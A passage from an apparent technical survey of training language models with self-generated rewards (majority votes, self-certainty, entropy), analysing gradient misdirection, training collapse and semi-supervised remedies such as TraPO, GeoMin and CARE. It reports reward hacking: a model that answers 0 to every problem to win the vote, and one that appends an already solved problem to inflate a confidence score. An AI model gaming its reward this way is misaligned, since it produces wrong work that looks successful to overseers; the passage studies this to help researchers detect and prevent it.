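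$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\lambda$ is the share of the correct update that is missing from the vote update. The vector $E_\perp$ is the part of the vote update at right angles to the correct update, and the misdirection $R$ is its length divided by the length of the correct update. If the correct update moves the model 10 units north and the vote update moves it 9 units north and 2 units east, the shrinkage is 0.1 and the misdirection is 0.2.

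Moderate shrinkage mostly slows training down, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is more serious because it moves the model somewhere else.

How misdirection changes with batch size follows from the way vectors add. If $B$ vectors have a typical length $s$ and an average alignment $\rho$, which is roughly the average cosine between pairs, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\left(1 + (B-1)\rho\right)$$

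If the vectors share a direction, the length of their sum eventually grows in proportion to $B$; otherwise $\rho$ is zero and the vectors largely cancel, so the length grows only as $\sqrt{B}$.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the problems have wrong labels. Applying the formula to their errors (subscript $e$) and to the correct gradients (subscript $g$), then dividing, gives

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

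As an example, let half of the labels be wrong, let the errors be as long as the correct gradients, and let the correct gradients have an alignment of 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on one model. The misdirection is then:

| Problems in the batch | Errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
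| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A large enough batch brings misdirection close to zero, however many labels are wrong, unless the errors share a direction. The formula doesn't cover shrinkage, so a large batch can't help if the wrong labels have cancelled most of the correct update.

### Measurements on five models

To see which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates from both kinds of label on the same responses and measured the cosine between the two updates. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

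Even two updates from correct answers don't have a cosine of 1 if they come from different problems, because each problem adds its own noise. The researchers corrected for this by splitting the problems into two halves. Let $X$ be the cosine between the vote update from one half and the correct-answer update from the other. Let $Y$ be the cosine between the two correct-answer updates, and $Z$ the cosine between the two vote updates. Then

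$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates the cosine that the two kinds of update would have without the noise. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, $X$ was 0.360, $Y$ was 0.371 and $Z$ was 0.352, so $c$ is about 1. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Correct vs. correct ($Y$) | Vote vs. correct ($X$) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
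| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the expected update from rewarding the majority answer pointed in the same direction as the expected update from rewarding the correct answer, within the margin of error. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradient errors caused by wrong majority answers were about as unrelated to one another as gradients from random rewards, while the correct-answer gradients were 30 to 60 times more aligned. A plausible reason is that good solutions to different problems share patterns, while wrong answers are wrong in different ways.

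These figures exclude problems where all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because known answers produce no update there. Majority votes can still produce one, and on a problem the model never solves, they always reward a wrong answer. When the researchers included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Larger batches may therefore be necessary when many problems are too hard.

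### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Randomly flipped rewards show why the number of errors can matter less than their pattern. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct, and each reward has a 30 percent chance of switching from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. On average, a correct solution now earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0.3:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
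| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Original reward minus average | +0.75 | −0.25 | |
| Expected reward after flips | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Expected reward minus average | +0.30 | −0.10 | |

Both differences from the average are 40 percent of their original size. So if the algorithm subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update points in the same direction but is 40 percent as long. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ below one half scales the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. The flips also add noise, but it is independent across problems, so it shrinks as the batch grows.

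*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a similar measure for checkers that make the two kinds of error at different rates. The measure is the share of correct responses the checker accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. Here that is 0.7 minus 0.3, again 0.4.

Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of rewards by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. On every problem, this rule favors short solutions over long ones, so the errors add up. The corrected cosines on Qwen3-1.7B-Base were:

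| Approximate share flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With 30 percent of rewards flipped by length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

Rewards that favor one kind of response on every problem have a milder form of the same weakness. An existing reward model had a corrected cosine of 0.982, and a reward for the model's own confidence had one of 0.969 after the researchers controlled for response length. Both were measurably below 1, and although the angles are only about 11 and 14 degrees, a larger batch won't reduce them. The confidence reward had lower cosines on the two Llama models, at 0.79 and 0.76.

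### Wrong labels that still do harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are much less optimistic about wrong labels. They rechecked the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used for training and found that at least 16 percent were correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the answers that were wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels, and no better than when rewarded only for answer format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and even 10 percent wrong labels lowered it by about 1.5 points.

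Zhu and Kang kept their labels fixed and went through the same problems three times, while Wilson and colleagues took a new vote on new problems at every step. When Wilson and colleagues labeled a partly trained model's responses with the original model's majority answers, the labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered only 63 percent of the correct update, compared with 98 percent for fresh votes. Old labels could explain part of the disagreement between the two papers, though neither tests this directly.

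Human mistakes can also harm training. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62 percent of 600 problems that ask for a database query. Models trained on the original versions were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Annotators may repeat the same kinds of mistake across problems, which would make the errors accumulate, but Zhu and Kang did not measure this.

### Similar updates, different results

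Even when each update based on majority votes closely matches the one based on correct answers, a full training run can produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with votes and one with known answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of individual responses on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with known answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with votes and 84.5 percent with known answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its majority answer more consistently, while training on known answers also made that answer correct more often.

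Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly close the gap, so errors in the direction of single updates probably aren't the main cause. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, which may have contributed. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for correct-answer updates, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

The training runs were short and used only one model, from the Qwen family, which can improve even with random rewards. The cosines also compare raw gradients, which the optimizer rescales before updating the parameters. Wilson and colleagues expect known answers to have the largest advantage where the model has the same misconception about many problems, or where training repeats the same problems until errors on them build up.

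TTRL trains on the same problems repeatedly, up to 80 times on AIME 2024. On the three models where Wilson and colleagues measured it, the direction shared by the correct-answer gradients began to outweigh the noise from individual problems only at batch sizes of 37 to 66. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so cancellation across a batch probably doesn't fully explain TTRL's gains there.

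## When does training on a model's own agreement or confidence collapse?

Majority voting rewards a response for agreeing with the model's other answers. A confidence reward uses the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote, so it doesn't need a final answer. Training on either can improve a model for tens or hundreds of steps and then ruin it. The worst failures happen when the policy learns a habit that earns the reward regardless of the problem.

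### Two confidence rewards

A confident model puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step and very little on the rest. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure of this called self-certainty. For a response $o$ with $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, it is

$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

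where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and the model's own prediction. Their method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO instead of checking answers.

The other common measure is entropy, which is high when the model is undecided. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reward the negative sum of the entropies at each position:

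$$r(o) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} p_i(j)\log p_i(j)$$

Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) also train on confidence, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*.

The two measures can disagree. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the values at a single position would be:

| Token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
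| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| Almost 0.5 twice, one in a million twice | 5.87 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the model still doesn't clearly favor either of two tokens, but self-certainty is highest because the other two have probabilities close to zero. Self-certainty has no upper limit, while entropy can't fall below zero. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct.

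The summed entropy reward favors short responses because each extra token adds entropy. Self-certainty is instead averaged over tokens, so a policy can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict. If a 400-token solution averages 15 and the policy appends 400 more tokens that average 25, the score rises to 20 although the solution is no better.

### The first gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. These are the results on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, in percent:

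| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Known answers | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority votes | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training on self-certainty improved math performance about three-quarters as much as training on known answers, and self-certainty was the only reward that improved programming. Some gains came from more basic changes. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot before training, and its MATH-500 score rose from 9.0 to 53.0 percent.

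Qwen2.5-3B made its entire mathematics gain within ten steps, reaching 61.8 percent, slightly above its final score. The programming score kept rising after the mathematics score had leveled off.

The main argument for confidence rewards is that models tend to be more confident when they are right. Zhao and colleagues found that this was still true after training, and that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better in the Intuitor model than in the one trained on known answers. They saw no reward hacking in the Intuitor model.

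### What happens on a single problem

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 40 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent of the time, and various other answers 25 percent of the time. Majority voting rewards the wrong answer. In the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.5$, the rewarded answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta} = e^2$, or about 7.39, before rescaling:

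| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 0.40 | 1 | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Training on a model's own agreement or confidence concentrates probability on an answer the model already preferred, which researchers call sharpening. Self-generated rewards can reinforce a model's preferences whether or not they are correct, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), as cited by Wilson and colleagues.

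Sharpening doesn't necessarily lower average accuracy. If a second problem has the first two probabilities swapped, the right answer leads by 40 to 35 percent, and training raises it to 83 percent. Average accuracy on the two problems then rises from 37.5 to about 46 percent, even though the model has almost stopped solving the first.

A vote among a few samples can also pick the less likely answer. In the first problem, if the other answers are widely scattered, the right answer would win about 40% of 16-sample votes. Luck can therefore decide which answer gets ahead early in training. Once an answer has a large lead, later votes nearly always reinforce it.

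### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, turn this example into a general statement. Let $y^*$ be the policy's most likely answer to a problem. If training rewards the majority answer, they prove that

$$\pi(y^* \mid x) \to 1$$

as training continues. If $y^*$ is wrong, the policy ends up always giving a wrong answer and earning the full reward.

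The proof simplifies training by treating one problem at a time and giving every possible output its own adjustable score, so training on one problem can't affect another. It also assumes a small learning rate and that the sampled majority is always the policy's most likely answer. It leaves out the KL penalty, which is why the limit is 1 and not the 0.83 in the example.

The proof's conclusion that the log-probability of $y^*$ reaches zero doesn't follow just from the fact that it keeps rising and can't exceed zero, because it could level off below zero. The conclusion still holds because in this model the increases fade out only as the probability of $y^*$ approaches 1.

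The proposition explains why a wrong majority answer can take over a problem, but not why a model would start giving the same answer to different problems. If training sharpened the model's answers to each problem independently, the final accuracy would roughly equal the accuracy of the initial majority answers, which is usually higher than that of individual responses. For accuracy to fall far below its starting point, training on some problems has to make the model worse at others.

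### A model that answered 0

Rahman and colleagues observed this kind of damage when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with majority votes. At each step, the model answered every problem in the batch 16 times. The vote counted all 16 answers, and the first eight were used for training. Test scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

In one of two published responses from step 846, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both responses then gave 0 as the final answer. All the other responses gave 0 too, so both responses earned the full reward.

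GRPO can't correct a policy when all of its sampled answers get the same reward, because equal rewards provide no training signal. Only the KL penalty then pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

Other runs failed in different ways:

| Model and subject | Reward | When decline began | Sign visible without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Majority votes | After about 500 steps | The same final answer to different problems |
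| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Majority votes | After a jump in reward | The jump itself |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Self-certainty | After about 200 steps | None described |
| Small Qwen2.5 model, mathematics | Self-certainty from a fixed model | Near step 100 | A sharp increase in response length |

The first three runs are from Rahman and colleagues, and the last is from Zhao and colleagues. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also got worse at mathematics under both rewards while its training reward rose. Wilson and colleagues cite further reports of collapse, including *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* by Shafayat and colleagues (2025) and a 2026 study by Jin and colleagues on programming.

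The two groups report different results for self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues found it stable when the current policy computed the scores, and reported gains on Llama and OLMo models as well as larger Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues also used the current policy, but training collapsed in every setting they tried. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.005 in Zhao and colleagues' main Intuitor experiments. They also used fewer problems: with 1,024 problems and 64 per step, they had trained on each one about 12 times by step 200. Neither group tested which of these differences matters.

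### Why one answer can spread to every problem

The KL-penalized objective favors giving each problem's original majority answer over answering 0 everywhere. Suppose a model initially gives the majority answer to each problem 40 percent of the time and 0 only 1 percent of the time. Either policy would earn a reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9, for always giving the original majority answer and $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6, for always answering 0.

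With $\beta = 0.5$, the second policy scores 1.84 points lower on the objective, so the penalty rules it out. With $\beta = 0.001$, the difference is only 0.004. These figures are only a rough guide to actual training, because GRPO rescales the rewards. When the difference is that small, the outcome depends mostly on which policy is easier to learn. Giving the right majority answer to 1,024 problems requires learning 1,024 different answers, while answering 0 every time requires learning only one.

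The habit could start on problems that the model can't solve. Its wrong answers to a hard problem are usually scattered, so a default answer such as 0 might win the vote with only a small share of the answers. If this happens on many hard problems, training on each of those votes makes 0 more likely, and the habit can spread to problems where 0 had been rare. Easy problems stop contributing to the update once the model answers them unanimously, so hard problems have more and more influence on it.

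This would also reconcile the collapses with the success of majority voting in the previous section. There, Wilson and colleagues found that errors from wrong majority answers mostly cancel across a batch if they point in unrelated directions. When the wrong answer is the same everywhere, the errors add up. For a batch of 256 problems, with errors as large as the correct gradients and an alignment of 0.02 among the correct gradients, their formula gives this misdirection:

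| Share of problems with wrong labels | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 1.94 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 3.89 |

Identical errors on 5 percent of the problems misdirect training about as much as unrelated errors on 60 percent. Real errors would never be identical, since the problems and solutions differ, but they don't need to be for the damage to build up.

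This account of the collapse is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues analyzed a run only up to step 20, before any collapse, when its errors were still almost unrelated. Researchers could test the account directly by measuring how closely the errors align at checkpoints before and after a model starts repeating one answer.

Their results for self-certainty do fit the explanation. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the errors from the Intuitor reward had an average alignment of 0.049, compared with 0.0003 for majority votes and 0.008 for the correct gradients. The errors of a confidence reward therefore share a direction from the start. The overall update still pointed mostly the right way, which could explain why confidence rewards help at first. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed under self-certainty but stayed stable under majority voting on the same subject.

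### Fixed labels and fixed scorers

Keeping the reward fixed as the policy changes is one proposed remedy, but training became less stable when Zhao and colleagues used the original model instead of the current policy to compute self-certainty. Near step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the score, responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed.

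Freezing the answers should work better than freezing a scorer. If the original model votes on every problem before training begins, a policy that always answers 0 gets no reward on problems with a different recorded answer. This removes the incentive for the collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed.

The drawback of fixed labels is that the policy can't correct the wrong ones as it improves, and it may memorize them if it trains on them repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues also found that old labels produced much less of the correct update than fresh votes did. Fixed labels therefore protect against one kind of collapse but reduce how much the policy can improve.

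### Early stopping

Early stopping lets developers keep the gains made before the decline, although it doesn't make the reward safer. It suits self-certainty well, since Qwen2.5-3B made all of its MATH-500 gain within ten steps. Choosing when to stop is hard because decline began anywhere from step 100 to step 500 in these runs, and the reward can rise during either progress or collapse.

Developers can look for other signs of collapse without any labels. One is a large share of identical final answers in a batch of problems whose numerical answers should differ, though some repetition is normal on multiple-choice questions. Another is written reasoning that doesn't support the final answer, as in both of the published responses that ended in 0.

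Some changes appear before accuracy falls. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84 percent at step 8 to 75 percent at step 20, while the majority answers remained about as accurate. The votes also became steadily more concentrated. The policy's entropy rose sharply after step 15, so a run that is going wrong does not always show low entropy.

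### Choosing the problems

A curriculum controls which problems the model sees and when. Starting with problems that the model usually solves should help, because the majority answer is more often right on those problems and default answers are less likely to win the vote. But the same risk returns if later stages add problems that the model can't solve.

The best evidence for selecting problems comes from the SeRL experiments, in which a Llama model learned to answer 0 unless a filter removed problems where its responses agreed too little or too much. But the filter checks only agreement, so it would keep a problem where half the responses gave the same default answer, even if that answer was wrong. The filter may therefore only delay collapse in longer training.

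### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward, called CoVo, that looks at how a solution reaches its answer. They divide the solution into steps and calculate how likely the model would be to give each candidate answer if it stopped there. The candidates are the final answers from all the sampled solutions. Two measures follow:

- Consistency is the share of these points at which the solution's own final answer is the most likely candidate.
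- Volatility is how far into the solution another candidate was last ahead, as a fraction of its length.

Suppose a solution has five such points, numbered 0 to 4, and favors an answer other than its final one at points 0 and 1. Its consistency is 0.6 and its volatility is 0.2. If it favored another answer at points 0 through 3, its consistency would be 0.2 and its volatility 0.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct responses had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24.

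The simpler version of the reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all solutions with the same final answer. The main version treats each solution as a vector, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and uses the length of the average vector. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, that volatility doesn't affect the reward. The main version therefore penalizes solutions for settling on an answer at different points, but not for all settling late. CoVo also adds a bonus for unlikely reasoning steps to encourage variety.

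On MATH-500, the results were close to those from majority voting:

| Model | Before | Known answers | Majority votes | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

CoVo's lead over majority voting is one or two problems out of 500. Its training curves are better evidence, because its rewards stayed accurate while those from majority voting became less reliable. But CoVo was trained for only one pass through the data, so the curves don't show whether it would collapse under the many repetitions in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues.

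CoVo would probably give a low reward to the first responses that derive 68.4 grams and then answer 0, as long as some other response still gives 68.4 as its final answer. If every response answers 0, there is no other candidate to compare, so consistency is automatically perfect. The probabilities used to compare candidates also come from the policy itself. Once the policy is likely to answer 0 to any problem, 0 will be the most likely candidate from the first step, and CoVo will score the responses as consistent.

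Preparing the model before reinforcement learning is a better-supported remedy. In a test by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting became effective for Llama-3.2-3B after the same training on explicit reasoning that helped it learn from eight problems, whereas Meta's instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. Labels are still needed, because the preparation itself relied on solutions with known answers.

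## Can a few known answers make self-generated labels reliable?

A developer who can pay for answers to only some training problems can use semi-supervised RLVR to train on labeled and unlabeled problems at once. This method scores responses to labeled problems against the known answers, and responses to unlabeled problems against the model's majority answers. The known answers can also help decide which majority answers to trust. *DE-Venus* (2026) divides the process into three stages: choosing the data, constructing rewards for unlabeled problems, and correcting those rewards during training.

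Methods of this kind get close to full supervision with 10 to 20 percent of the labels. Two papers also report beating it, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Mixing the two groups is not enough

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labeled problems, and the model averaged 39.4 percent on six mathematics tests. Adding 3,000 unlabeled problems with majority-vote rewards gave 39.2 percent. Using confidence rewards for those same problems instead gave between 39.7 and 40.0 percent.

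Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that unfiltered majority votes can even cancel the benefit of labels. They labeled a random 20 percent of the problems and used the model's majority answers for the rest. This worked worse than training on the labeled problems alone. Training no longer collapsed when they used the correct answers to remove only the wrong votes, so those votes were the main cause of the collapse. A developer without the correct answers has to guess which votes are wrong.

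### TraPO: comparing learning curves

Yang and colleagues' method, TraPO, assumes that when a model learns something general from labeled problems, its answers to similar unlabeled problems should improve at a similar pace. It works as follows:

1. In each pass through the data, the model answers every problem eight times. The pass rate $P_t(x)$ is the share of responses that match the known answer or, for an unlabeled problem, the majority answer.
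2. The pass rates so far form a curve, $T(x) = (P_1(x), \dots, P_t(x))$. The average curve of the labeled problems, $\bar T$, serves as the reference.
3. For the first eight passes or so, only labeled problems change the model, while the curves of the unlabeled ones accumulate.
4. After that, an unlabeled problem joins the training if its curve is among the most similar 10 percent or if its similarity reaches a threshold $\Gamma$, usually 0.4:

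$$\text{sim}(x) = \frac{T(x)\cdot \bar T}{\|T(x)\|\,\|\bar T\|}, \qquad \text{keep } x \text{ if } x \in \text{top } 10\% \ \text{ or } \ \text{sim}(x) \ge \Gamma$$

The curves of the selected problems then become part of the reference.

The similarity does carry information about correctness, since the model was more than 40 points more accurate on the most similar tenth of the unlabeled problems than on the least similar tenth. But the published formula can't fully explain how TraPO selects problems. Suppose the reference curve rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A flat curve at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.91, and a curve that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 still has 0.67. Because pass rates are never negative, a threshold of 0.4 would accept almost every problem. Yet in the tests reported in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), TraPO selected only 12.3 percent of the unlabeled problems whose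 majority answers were right. The code may calculate the similarity differently from the published formula.

These are the main results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The general tests cover science and other subjects.

| Training data | Six mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled, majority votes | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
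| 4,000 labeled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

In the detailed results, TraPO with 4,000 labels beat the run with 45,000 labels on six of nine benchmarks, although according to the abstract it won on all of them. It was ahead on AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and all three general tests, tied on Minerva, and behind on AIME 2024 (24.3 to 25.1 percent) and AMC (60.0 to 62.0 percent).

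The 0.1-point lead in mathematics is too small to mean anything, because the average varied by about 0.4 points across three repetitions of the 1,000-label experiment. The fluctuations may be even larger, since with 1,000 problems in total, labeling half of them gave 39.1 percent and labeling a quarter gave 40.6 percent. Yang and colleagues also took the 45,000-label model's scores from another paper instead of training it themselves.

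### GeoMin: comparing internal features

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TraPO, look at the model's internal activations instead of its pass rates. At each layer, they take the activations at the last token of a response and scale them to length 1, which leaves a direction $z$. During training, the directions for correct and incorrect responses to labeled problems gradually separate. GeoMin describes each group with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

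$$f_c(z) \propto e^{\kappa_c\, \mu_c \cdot z}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, $\mu_c$ is the group's average direction, and $\kappa_c$ measures how tightly the group clusters around it. The affinity of a new response to a group is $\rho_c(z) = \log \mathbb{E}[e^{z\cdot z_c}]$, where $z_c$ is a random direction from that group.

The first 100 of 400 training steps use only labeled problems. If a wrong response to a problem looks more like the correct group than some right response does, GeoMin triples the advantages for that problem. This teaches the model to separate the groups faster. The unlabeled problems then enter, each with a score for its majority answer:

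$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \sigma_k \sum_{l}\left(\rho_1(z_k^{(l)}) - \rho_0(z_k^{(l)})\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses, and $l$ runs over the tenth of the layers that best separate the two groups. The sign $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ if response $k$ gives the majority answer and $-1$ if it doesn't. Suppose five of eight responses give the majority answer and have inner sums of $0.4$ each, and the other three have inner sums of $-0.3$ each. The score is $(5 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.3)/8$, or about $0.36$. If the majority responses look incorrect and the others look correct, the inner sums change sign and the score is about $-0.36$.

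To avoid a fixed cutoff, GeoMin fits two bell curves to the scores and keeps a problem if it more likely belongs to the higher one:

$$\text{keep } x \text{ if } P(\text{higher group} \mid s) > 0.5$$

This selected 88.5 percent of the problems whose majority answer was correct. Of the selected answers, 89.5 percent were right, compared with 81.8 percent for TraPO.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and difficult mathematics problems, 10 percent of them labeled:

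| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Majority votes, 10% labels | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO, 10% labels | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin, 10% labels | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All labels | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat the fully supervised run on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, but lost on AIME 2025, Minerva and two of the three general tests. TraPO's advantage over simple mixing was 3.4 points in its own paper but 0.6 here.

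The unlabeled problems contributed less than the comparison with full supervision suggests. Without them, GeoMin's mathematics average fell by 1.7 points, to about 46.2 percent. Training with 10 percent of the labels and extra weight on confusing problems therefore came within half a point of full supervision without any pseudo-labels.

### RLAVR: choosing which problems to label

TraPO and GeoMin start with a fixed set of labels. Wang and colleagues instead let the training process request labels for particular problems, a setting they call reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the GRPO advantages. If $A$ contains the advantages from the correct answer and $\tilde A$ those from the majority answer, the corrective advantage gap is

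$$\text{CAG} = \|A - \tilde A\|$$

In one of their examples, two of eight responses give the winning answer, 3, and only one gives the correct answer, 6. The vote assigns the first two an advantage of +1.73 each and the correct response −0.58. The known answer would give them −0.38 and +2.65, so the gap is 4.41. Applying the formula to other cases shows which problems it favors:

| Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Other answers | CAG |
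|---|---|---|---|
| 8 responses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5.66 |

A label helps most when the model often finds the right answer but one wrong answer gets more votes. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, the label doesn't help this update, because there is no correct response to reinforce. CAG therefore doesn't just select the problems where the model is most confidently wrong.

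The gap also indicates how badly a vote misdirects the update. In the simplest case, where the gradients of the eight responses to a problem are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the correct update and the vote update is $1 - \text{CAG}^2/16$. The cosine is −0.22 for the example above and −1 in the last row, where the vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction.

Calculating CAG requires the correct answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, has to predict it. Two small neural networks examine the model's activations, the lengths of the responses and how the answers are distributed. The first estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. In most experiments, the quarter of the problems with the highest estimates keep their majority answers, with less weight when the estimate is lower. For the rest, the second network estimates the probability $d_k$ that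 exactly $k$ of the responses outside the majority are correct. The expected gap is

$$\hat s = \sum_k d_k\, \text{CAG}(k)$$

CARE requests labels for the problems with the highest $\hat s$, up to 20 percent of the batch, and discards the others. It also uses the new labels to train the two networks.

These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Votes only | Votes and random 20% labels | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
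|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE came within about a point of full supervision on three of the models but trailed it by four points on Qwen3-4B-Base. The differences between methods were larger on logic puzzles, where majority voting failed badly. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 9.4 percent with votes alone, 91.0 percent with CARE and 92.7 percent with all labels.

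The 20 percent budget applies to each batch, and training made two passes through the 17,398 mathematics problems. If the problems labeled in the second pass differed from those labeled in the first, CARE could have used answers to as many as 40 percent of the problems.

### Checking factual claims

Answers to mathematics problems are easy to compare, and many already exist, but deciding whether evidence supports a medical or political claim can require an expert. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for this second task in *DECOMPOSERL*. Given a claim and a document, the model writes a series of questions, answers them from the document and decides whether it supports or refutes the claim.

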